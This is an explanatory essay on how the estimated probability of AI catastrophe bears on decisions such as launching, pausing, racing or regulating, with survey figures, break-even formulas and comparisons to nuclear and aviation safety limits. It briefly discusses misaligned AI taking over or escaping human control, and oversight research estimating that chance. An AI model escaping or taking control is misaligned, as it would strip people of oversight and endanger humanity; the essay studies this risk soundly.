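# When the Overall Probability of AI Catastrophe Matters for a Decision

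## What the number measures and how a decision uses it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many AI researchers think that building it could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably grave, permanent loss of human control. The overall probability of that outcome is the risk level, written p. People informally call their estimate of it P(doom), short for "probability of doom".

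The term was the jargon of a fairly small circle until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed, as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely put the odds at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Such a figure is a judgment, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate p the way engineers calculate the failure rate of an aircraft engine. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

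Critics reply that the overall probability of AI catastrophe should not change what anyone does. Whether they are right depends on the decision and on whether the number measures what matters for that decision, which it often does not.

### The spread of estimates

The largest recent sample comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% when asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Across 1,489 answers to three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten invitees responded, and AI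 Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues it used to find participants.

In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. That figure still circulates, but comparing it with the new 51% would overstate the rise in worry, because the 38% comes from a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans. On the same survey's direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave more than 10%, depending on the wording, according to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The median on the general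 question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for 2023, compared with 18.3% now. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

People who work or have worked at the AI companies give figures from 10% to 70%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes an estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, offered as a personal view (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes an interview series in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two more, from Geoffrey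 Irving and Marcus Williams. The lowest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which polled a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026.

| Who | Event | Horizon | Condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated | None stated | 10% (median) | Portfolio |
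| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress | 2% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | A decade | None stated | Over 10% | Financial Express |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | None stated | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
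| Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

### What moves the figure

Only two rows of that table, Nanda's and Irving's, have the same event, horizon and condition. The estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different things.

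A person's probability of AI catastrophe can double depending on how catastrophe is defined. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate it, he sees a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for instance because the AI serves a regime with abhorrent values. His risk of either outcome is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, and he could honestly give either 20% or 44% as his P(doom). Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes takeover from extinction, arguing that a takeover by misaligned AI would probably kill a large fraction of humanity but seems unlikely to kill everyone. The expert panel's threshold, the death of over a tenth of humanity, includes disasters that nearly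 nine in ten people survive and excludes a loss of control in which nobody dies. Some people also use P(doom) for the risk from every source, including nuclear war. In the rapid-progress scenario, the panel's median for a catastrophe of that size was 15% from any cause and 10% from AI.

An estimate's time limit also matters, and it gets lost in retelling. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", which has about four years left at most. The expert panel's median estimate under rapid progress rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. In the 2023 survey, however, the extinction question drew the same 5% with a 100-year limit as without one, IFLScience reports. Perhaps researchers expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or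 perhaps they paid little attention to the date. A decision to launch superintelligence requires an estimate over the long horizon, because whoever launches it takes on the risk in 2080 as well as in 2030.

Then there are the conditions. An unconditional estimate covers every way the future might go, including futures in which nobody builds advanced AI. If nothing goes wrong without such AI, the two kinds of estimate stand in a simple relation:

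P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, given that someone builds it).

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a claim about the last factor, assuming that developers use present methods. A reader who fully accepted that claim but thought governments had an even chance of preventing anyone from building superhuman AI would have an unconditional P(doom) of 50%.

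Estimates also depend on policy, though people state this condition less often. Alexander's 20% assumes that companies keep pursuing safety about as much as they do now; if they did only what normal commercial incentives encourage, he would put it at 50%. At a public event at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question with the word "unimpeded" added. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the added word and the self-selected audience among several likely reasons for the gap, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed. Critics also complain that the survey questions are vague. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one survey and regretted it, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates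 Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions specify no mechanism for extinction.

### The break-even rule

The plainest use of p is in a go/no-go decision: a choice between launching a system and not launching it, with no third option. Let success be worth G and the safe alternative, not launching, be worth S. Let catastrophe be worth nothing. A launch succeeds with probability 1 − p, so its expected value (the value of each outcome times its probability, added up) is

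(1 − p) × G + p × 0 = (1 − p)G.

Launching is the better choice only if (1 − p)G exceeds S. Dividing by G and rearranging gives p < 1 − S/G. The break-even probability, at which the two options are equally good, is therefore

p* = 1 − S/G.

Suppose the world without the system is worth 95% of what it would be worth if the system succeeded. With G at 100 and S at 95, p* = 1 − 0.95 = 5%. If the risk is 3%, launching is worth 97, which is more than 95, so the launch should go ahead. If the risk is 10%, launching is worth only 90, so it should not. Two advisers who put the risk at 10% and 50% would therefore both oppose the launch, while two who put it at 3% and 10% would give opposite advice even though their estimates are much closer together.

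Only the ratio of S to G affects p*. If success were worth twenty times as much as the safe alternative, p* would be 95%. G and S measure how good each future is, not how rich it is, and economists who have put numbers on longer lives and faster growth get very different break-even figures. The safe alternative has its own dangers, such as wars, pandemics and a possible launch by a rival, and a proper value for S includes them.

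The rule also shows why the definition of catastrophe has practical weight. If catastrophe is worth some amount C instead of zero, launching is better when (1 − p)G + pC exceeds S, and the break-even probability becomes

p* = (G − S)/(G − C).

With G still at 100 and S at 95, a catastrophe that leaves half the value of success (C = 50) gives p* = 5/50 = 10%. A future worse than extinction, say C = −100, gives p* = 5/200 = 2.5%. So an estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity does not belong in a formula that treats catastrophe as the loss of all value.

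### The level of risk and a change in the level

Suppose now that the launch is going to happen whatever anyone does, and the only open choice is whether to pay a cost c for a safety measure that lowers the risk from p to p − Δ. Without the measure the future is worth (1 − p)G. With it, the future is worth (1 − p + Δ)G − c. The difference is

ΔG − c,

and p has dropped out. With G at 100, a measure that removes one percentage point of risk is worth 1 before its cost, whether it takes the risk from 60% to 59% or from 6% to 5%.

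Alexander gives an estimate of this second kind. He thinks P(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that had years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team working in a rush. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to fund the good team, even if all they know about P(doom) with the mediocre team is that it must be at least 20%. But they can't use the estimate alone to decide whether to launch. If the break-even probability is 5%, launching is the better choice after a fall from 22% to 2%, but not after a fall from 60% to 40%, although both are falls of 20 points.

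The level of p matters for several decisions besides a launch. A pause, meaning a delay of limited length, gives up some benefits now to gain time for safety work, so its value depends on how much risk there is to remove. A society may set a tolerability limit, a risk level above which it forbids an activity whatever the benefits, and must then compare p with that limit. How much coercion could be justified to enforce a ban depends partly on how likely the harm is without one. Spending decisions depend on the level whenever a program removes a share of the risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points. For example, cutting the risk by a tenth removes five points if p is 50% and a tenth of a point if p is 1%.

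### The probability for the option on the table

Each of these decisions depends on the risk if the option under consideration is chosen, and a published P(doom) is often a different number. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"* complains that people treat P(doom) as a fact of nature, like the Planck constant, when it depends on what humanity does about AI.

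An unconditional estimate can badly mislead a decision-maker. Someone might think that superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if anyone launches it, and that governments have an even chance of stopping the launch. Their overall estimate is then 10%. If the break-even probability is 15%, launching would look justified at 10% but not at 20%. The right input is 20%, since the overall estimate is lower only because it includes the chance that governments stop the launch. Some real forecasts may be low for a similar reason. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some members of the expert panel doubted that an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules first. A legislator who cited those low forecasts as a reason to pass no rules would remove the protection that the forecasts assumed.

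A probability conditional on current policy can mislead a decision about whether to change that policy. Suppose a successful launch is worth G = 100, not launching is worth S = 85, and a catastrophe is worth 0, so launching is the better choice only if the risk is below p* = 15%. If the risk under current policy is 20%, launching has an expected value of 80, and not launching looks better. But suppose a law requiring more safety work would cut the risk to 12% and lower the value of a successful launch to 98. Launching under that law has an expected value of 0.88 × 98, or about 86, which is better than either other option. The 20% is accurate, but it applies only to launching under the current policy, which the law would replace.

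Such a choice requires one probability per policy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come close to that format in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked experts about 24 risks, first on current trajectories and then with cost-effective precautions in place. MIT Sloan reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome on current trajectories, and that five stayed above 10% with the precautions. The study counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, which is far too low a threshold for a decision about extinction, but a government could use a pair of figures like that. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so a government deciding whether to regulate would still need the probability with regulation.

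## The view that the level of risk changes little

Some people who take AI catastrophe seriously think its exact probability hardly matters. The user harsimony makes this case most directly in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post starts from the claim that AI plausibly has more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers seem less likely than that to cause one. AI is therefore already the most important of these risks at 1%, and a higher estimate wouldn't change its rank.

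Whether the risk is 1% or 99%, harsimony thinks researchers probably need to try as many approaches as possible, and quickly. In the post, harsimony challenges readers to name a project they would firmly reject at a risk of 1–10% but consider at 90–99%. A commenter argues that companies and governments don't need to narrow the range either, because a 1% chance of extinction should already make them very cautious.

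The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known change of mind fits this view. He raised his estimate of the risk from about 5% to over 10%. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that his main conclusion, that the risk is disturbingly large, would have been true at either figure. The person asking could not tell whether the change affected any of Carlsmith's recommendations.

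### Why p cancels between safety projects

Simple algebra supports the sceptics when the choice is between two ways of making AI safer. As before, let the future be worth G without a catastrophe and nothing with one. Project A removes a share a of the risk, and project B, which costs the same, removes a share b. Funding A lowers the risk from p to (1 − a)p, which is worth apG. Funding B is worth bpG. The ratio of the two is

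apG / bpG = a/b,

and p has cancelled. If A removes 2% of the risk and B removes 1%, A is worth twice as much as B at any level of risk. At p = 5% the projects remove 0.1 and 0.05 percentage points, and at p = 80% they remove 1.6 and 0.8. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about the shares should fund the same project. If each project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, p never enters.

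There is some reason to think of work on a problem as solving a share of it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* assumes that returns to effort are roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of the resources spent on a problem solves a similar fraction of it. Its baseline is a 10% chance of a solution per doubling. A commenter on the post calls this an ignorance prior, a default for people who know little about a problem's structure. In practice, some doublings can matter much more than others. When COVID emerged, for example, nobody could have expected much from raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million, because neither sum would pay for distribution to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

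The cancellation also requires both projects to reduce risk in the same way. Suppose A removes a tenth of the whole risk, while B removes two percentage points by closing off one route to catastrophe, such as the theft of a dangerous model. A removes one point if p is 10%, which makes B better, and five points if p is 50%, which makes A better. The two are equal at 20%, so people whose estimates fall on either side of that figure should fund different projects, even though both are safety work.

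### Decisions in which p remains

Ranking safety projects doesn't settle whether the best one is worth doing. Suppose a rule would halve the risk but sacrifice benefits worth 5, and G is 100. The rule's benefit is 0.5 × p × 100 = 50p, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 10%. A government should therefore reject the rule if it puts the risk at 4% and adopt it if it puts the risk at 90%. This answers harsimony's challenge, at least for projects that sacrifice a lot compared with the value of the future. For a small research grant, the threshold could be so low that everyone in the debate puts the risk above it.

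More generally, p stays in the comparison whenever one of the options is not a way of lowering AI risk. The clearest example is a launch decision, which depends on whether p is below the break-even probability. The claim that 1% is enough to settle what companies and governments should do therefore holds only if the break-even probability is below 1%, which means the world without the system must be worth more than 99% of what success would bring. For someone who believes that, every figure between 1% and 99% gives the same answer. But for someone who expects success to double the value of the future, the break-even probability is 50%, so 1% and 99% give opposite answers.

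Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on setting priorities, raises a similar objection in the comments on harsimony's post. He would rather have robust, widely credible estimates of the risk than billions of dollars for reducing it, because budgets and judgments about whether some actions help or harm depend on those estimates. His example is the argument for racing to build advanced AI before someone else does, which requires a government to weigh the harm from a rival's unwelcome use of AI against the risk of an accidental catastrophe.

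*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* criticizes Shulman for giving no thresholds, and invents some to show what is missing: race if the risk is below 2%, definitely don't if it is above 10%, and race only as a last resort in between. Such a threshold is easy to derive once we have the other quantities. Suppose that going slowly lets a rival get ahead, which is a loss of 10 when G is 100, and that racing avoids this loss but raises the accident risk from p to 1.5p. Going slowly is worth 100(1 − p) − 10, and racing is worth 100(1 − 1.5p). Racing is better if 50p is less than 10, so the threshold is 20%. These inputs are also invented, and a different loss or increase in risk would change the threshold. But the example shows that a person can accept every other number in the argument and still need p to know whether racing helps.

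Comparisons with other good causes also depend on p. The benefit of buying malaria nets doesn't grow when AI becomes more dangerous, but the benefit of removing a given share of AI risk does. The size of p also matters when comparing AI with other existential risks. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* cites a rough estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of a 0.1% existential risk from nuclear war over the next century, and puts the figure many alignment researchers give for AI at around 30%. Suppose a dollar removes a share of the nuclear risk 50 times as large as the share of AI risk it could remove. Then the dollar does more good against nuclear war if the AI risk is 1%, and more good against AI if that risk is 30%, even though AI is the larger risk in both cases. The two uses are equally good if the AI risk is 5%. A commenter called Dagon made the general point to harsimony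 that a risk can be the most important one without being the best one to work on, because its size has to be multiplied by how much of it anyone can change.

In response to this criticism, harsimony agreed that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" was a better description of what doesn't matter. That claim is much weaker than the original, since 1% and 99% are about two orders of magnitude apart.

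### Effort measured in log-odds

A fixed share of the risk becomes an odd assumption when p is very high. A project that removes a tenth of a 99% risk raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10.9%, more than tenfold, yet a risk of 99% presumably means that the problem is extremely hard. The log-odds model avoids this. The odds of catastrophe are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 50% means odds of 1 and a risk of 90% means odds of 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

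L = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The model assumes that each unit of effort lowers L by the same amount, k. Because the slope of L with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), a small unit of effort lowers the risk by about

k × p(1 − p).

Suppose AI turns out safe only if safety research reaches a certain threshold of quality, and nobody knows how good the research will be. If it will almost certainly fall far short, or almost certainly be more than good enough, slightly better research probably changes nothing. Extra effort is most likely to change the outcome when the outcome is most in doubt. If the uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the bell curve, each unit of improvement shifts the log-odds of safety by the same amount wherever the threshold lies.

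Here is what happens when a large program of work halves the odds of catastrophe:

| Risk before | Risk after | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

When risk is low, halving the odds nearly halves the risk, so the model behaves like the fixed-share assumption. When risk is high, halving the odds nearly doubles the chance of survival, but that chance remains very small. For a small unit of effort, the formula gives a risk reduction of 0.25k at 50% risk and about 0.01k at either 1% or 99%, so the same work reduces risk about 25 times as much at 50% as at either of the other two levels.

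Small safety projects still share the factor p(1 − p), which cancels when a funder ranks them against each other but not when the funder compares safety work with something else. A higher p can also weaken the case for safety work, which in this model loses most of its value as the risk rises from 50% to 99%. harsimony says that worlds with 1% and 99% risk call for similar projects and similar resources. That holds in the log-odds model, but only because p(1 − p) is the same at 1% and 99%. A world at 50% would justify much more spending than either.

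Log-odds are also useful to pessimists. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a security expert warns that competition could cut a careless company's chance of building a secure product by a factor of ten, "from 0.0% to 0.0%". The loss is too small to show in rounded percentages, but in log-odds it is as large as any other tenfold fall from a tiny chance. People who disagree about p can therefore agree on how much a piece of research shifts the log-odds. They would still disagree about how many percentage points it adds to the chance of survival, which a funder with other uses for the money needs to know.

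A commenter on harsimony's post gives another argument that the starting level of risk doesn't matter, claiming that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both multiply the expected value of the future by ten. Only the second cut does, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first divides the risk by ten but raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%, which multiplies it by 1.1.

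Despite the mistake, the conclusion holds for the two starting points that happen to be used in the reply, though not in general. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% each add nine percentage points of survival, so each is worth 0.09G. Each cut also divides the odds of catastrophe by 11 (from 1/9 to 1/99, and from 99 to 9), so under the log-odds model they would take equal effort. But the same effort starting from 50% would bring the risk down to about 8%, a gain of nearly 42 points.

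### Whether to ask people for the number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, is extremely pessimistic about the risk but wants people to stop trading P(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his reasons. He wants probabilities that are conditional on what people do. He also says that two people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, that most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful figure, and that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may distort them. He says that in practice the number works like an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, who has given an estimate elsewhere, once declined to give an interviewer a figure because asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

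These are good reasons to distrust a number offered in conversation, but they don't show that a decision can be made without one. Asking for conditional probabilities amounts to asking for a better estimate of p(doom). Two people who both put the risk at 50% but have different models may well disagree about which safety measures would work, yet they could agree that 50% is too high for a launch. *Stop talking about p(doom)* adds that the term is ambiguous and makes poor rhetoric, but these objections again concern the term more than the probability.

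*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking people for their probability of AI catastrophe is modestly useful. Its author, whose own figure is around 80%, thinks two people who both know the arguments gain little from the question and would learn more by discussing how the world might survive. With a stranger who works at an AI company, however, the answer helps to decide what to talk about. The author would explain the case for worrying to a stranger who says less than 1%, but could go straight to discussing what someone in that job should do if the stranger says 80%, since they already agree on the danger.

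Asking people for their probability of AI catastrophe is more informative when their estimates vary widely. About half of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave less than 10%, so even a rough answer separates people who may want quite different policies. A rough answer would tell the questioner little if nearly everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%.

Yudkowsky proposes a replacement question: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" This usefully makes people say what they would do. One commenter objects that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and wonders whether Yudkowsky means one that leaves 50%, 10%, 1% or 0%. Another finds this objection needlessly intellectual, like refusing to say "replace the hinge" when asked how to fix a door because the repair might fail. But with a door, one can try the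 new hinge and see whether it works. Another participant guesses that "prevent" means reducing the risk from AI to around the background risk of nuclear war. On that reading, calling a policy sufficient requires estimating the risk that would remain under it and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

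## The view that a society should set a fixed limit on the risk

Someone who believes in a fixed tolerability limit doesn't need to work out how much good superintelligence might do, because a p above the limit rules out building it whatever the benefits.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team gives the clearest recent statement of this position in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025): "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades. They use 10% because many experts give roughly that figure, and they argue that a risk of that size already justifies the halt. They say that accepting it would be inconsistent with how societies manage other dangers. Regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere demand strict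 precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI and give up the American lead, but they judge these costs smaller than the danger of racing ahead. Their suggested conditions for ending the halt are qualitative, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. So their argument implies that 10% is above the limit, but they don't propose a percentage at which development could resume.

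### Limits in other industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a limit close to the pure form. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three regions, a scheme that HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. The bottom region contains risks that most people would consider trivial. The middle region contains risks that people tolerate for the benefits, provided that whoever creates the risks keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. The top region contains risks that HSE treats as unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE would rule out an activity in the top region unless someone could make it safer or there were exceptional reasons to keep it.

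HSE argues that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk, whereas society regards some risks as unacceptable. A risk can be unacceptable because harm is too likely, or because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, the second reason would rule out any chance of extinction, so the exact value of p would stop mattering. A numerical limit is less strict, because it allows a small enough chance of even the worst outcome.

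British, American and aviation regulators use the following figures:

| Regulator | What the figure limits | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker | Per person per year | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | Per person per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE | An accident that kills 50 or more people | Per industrial site per year | 1 in 5,000 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor core | Per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 |
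| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A large release of radioactive material | Per reactor per year | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | A catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | Per type of failure per flight hour | About 1 in a billion |

Regulators do not treat these figures as strict limits. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", since the risk in most industries is far lower. Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999–2000. Outright bans are also uncommon, but Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was very hard to control and the possible harm was severe. MIRI's reasoning is closer to the case for that ban than to any of the numbers in the table, since Scher and colleagues also argue that no existing control method could be trusted to work.

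The American nuclear figures are goals that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk calculations were too uncertain for quantitative objectives to serve as licensing requirements. The core-damage and large-release figures support two more basic objectives, which concern people who live near a plant. The first is that, for the average person within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The second applies the same percentage to cancer deaths within ten miles.

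The NRC also wants the risk to society from nuclear power to be comparable to or less than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity. A fixed tolerability limit leaves out this comparison. If every other source of power were more dangerous, the same reactor would meet this goal more easily.

In aviation, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is non-binding guidance on how manufacturers can show that their aircraft systems meet the binding safety rule. Aircraft engineers aim for a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure that could destroy the aircraft, or about 1 in 100 million over a ten-hour flight.

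At face value, these figures support MIRI's comparison. A 10% risk is 500 times the 1 in 5,000 risk at which HSE considers an accident with 50 deaths intolerable, and extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people. But HSE's figure covers one site in one year, while 10% is usually someone's estimate of the total risk from advanced AI.

### Converting a yearly limit into a one-off risk

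HSE's limit for members of the public is the easiest one to convert. Extinction would kill everyone, so a probability p of extinction also gives each living person a probability p of dying in it. If someone faces a yearly risk q for T years, their total risk is

1 − (1 − q)^T.

A person exposed to HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would face a 0.1% risk of death over ten years and a 0.8% risk over an 80-year life. A 10% risk of extinction is about twelve times that lifetime risk. If the whole 10% falls within one decade, it averages about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the limit.

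The gap is narrower for workers. Someone who worked for 40 years at HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have a 3.9% chance of being killed by their job. A 10% risk of death is less than three times that, although hardly anyone in Britain has a job as dangerous as HSE's limit allows.

The nuclear figures need a different conversion, because they apply to each reactor separately. Suppose a country has 100 reactors that each just meet the NRC's benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Over ten years, the chance of core damage in at least one reactor is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. A 10% risk of extinction is very different because far more people would die.

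The conversion from HSE's limit for individuals misses this, because it treats a billion deaths in one event the same as a billion separate deaths. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is a better starting point. Suppose, as a simple rule, that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For an event that kills 8 billion people, it would then be

(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000) = 1 in 800 billion per year.

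Over 80 years, that is a total of 1 in 10 billion, which is too small for any developer to demonstrate. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so this extrapolation is not official policy. But some regulators have considered being even stricter about large accidents. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed giving more weight to accidents that kill many people at once than to the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

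Limits borrowed from other industries allow a lifetime risk of between 1 in 10 billion and 0.8%, depending on the method. A 10% risk exceeds all of these limits, which is enough for Scher and colleagues' argument. But if someone puts p at 0.5%, the risk is acceptable under one method and too high under the other, and the practice of other industries gives them no basis for choosing between the two.

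### Los Alamos and the Compton constant

The best-known precedent for a limit on the risk of extinction comes from the development of the atomic bomb, when some of the physicists worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, is usually said to have decided that the work should stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, which is roughly 33,000 times smaller than 10%.

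The evidence for this story is thin. The three-in-a-million figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the first nuclear test, based on an interview with Compton. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Max Tegmark and his co-authors, calls the story apocryphal and gives a different version, in which Compton and colleagues estimated that the probability was below 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in a hundred thousand, and this persuaded him to support the test. That figure is ten times Buck's, and it is the most risk Compton thought there was, whereas Buck's is the most he would accept. The second version doesn't tell us how much risk he would have accepted.

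Tegmark and his co-authors call the AI equivalent the Compton constant, which is the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. They hope to estimate it by studying how often weaker AI systems successfully supervise stronger ones, and they think better estimates would have important implications for policy. A government that had such an estimate would still have to decide how high a Compton constant it would accept.

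A society would also have to decide how many times to take the risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* points out that if the danger recurs, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially over time. If a society permits any launch with a risk of up to 1%, and developers launch 20 systems that each independently carry a 1% risk, the chance of at least one loss of control is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A society that considers a 10% total risk unacceptable therefore has to limit the total as well as the risk from each launch.

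### How companies and governments limit AI risk now

AI companies have mostly avoided limits of this kind. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung observed that the companies used capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. A risk threshold would instead set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm.

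Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung write that a company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk from a model and comparing it with the threshold, or indirectly, by deciding how much risk is acceptable and then working out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, set with the help of risk thresholds, until estimates of AI risk become more reliable. Under this approach, p matters mostly when the company writes its rules and much less when it applies them to a new model.

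The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires something similar of the companies that sign it. They must state in advance how they will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must not go ahead unless they are. But the companies define the risk tiers themselves, mainly by capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different probabilities of catastrophe.

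When developers do rate the risk from misalignment, they tend to use words. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, its reports on new models, use ratings such as "low" and "very low". These ratings can't be compared with a numerical limit, because "very low" could mean one in a million, which satisfies the limit that HSE uses for the public, or 1%, which is a hundred times that limit for a full year. Words may be more honest than a made-up percentage, and readers can at least see whether the rating has gone up since the previous model. But they can't tell whether the company would accept a risk that they themselves would reject.

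### What risk the public would accept

If a limit is supposed to reflect the risk society will tolerate, an obvious step is to ask people how much they would accept. Pollsters more often ask how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who answers 5% might accept that risk in return for curing most diseases, or might want the development of superintelligence stopped. A useful survey would describe what superintelligence could bring and ask for the highest chance of extinction people would accept in return.

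HSE based its limit for accidents with many deaths on a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. After Parliament had discussed reports on the danger and improvements had been made at the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. This method is loosely democratic, but it requires a real case that the public has had a chance to debate.

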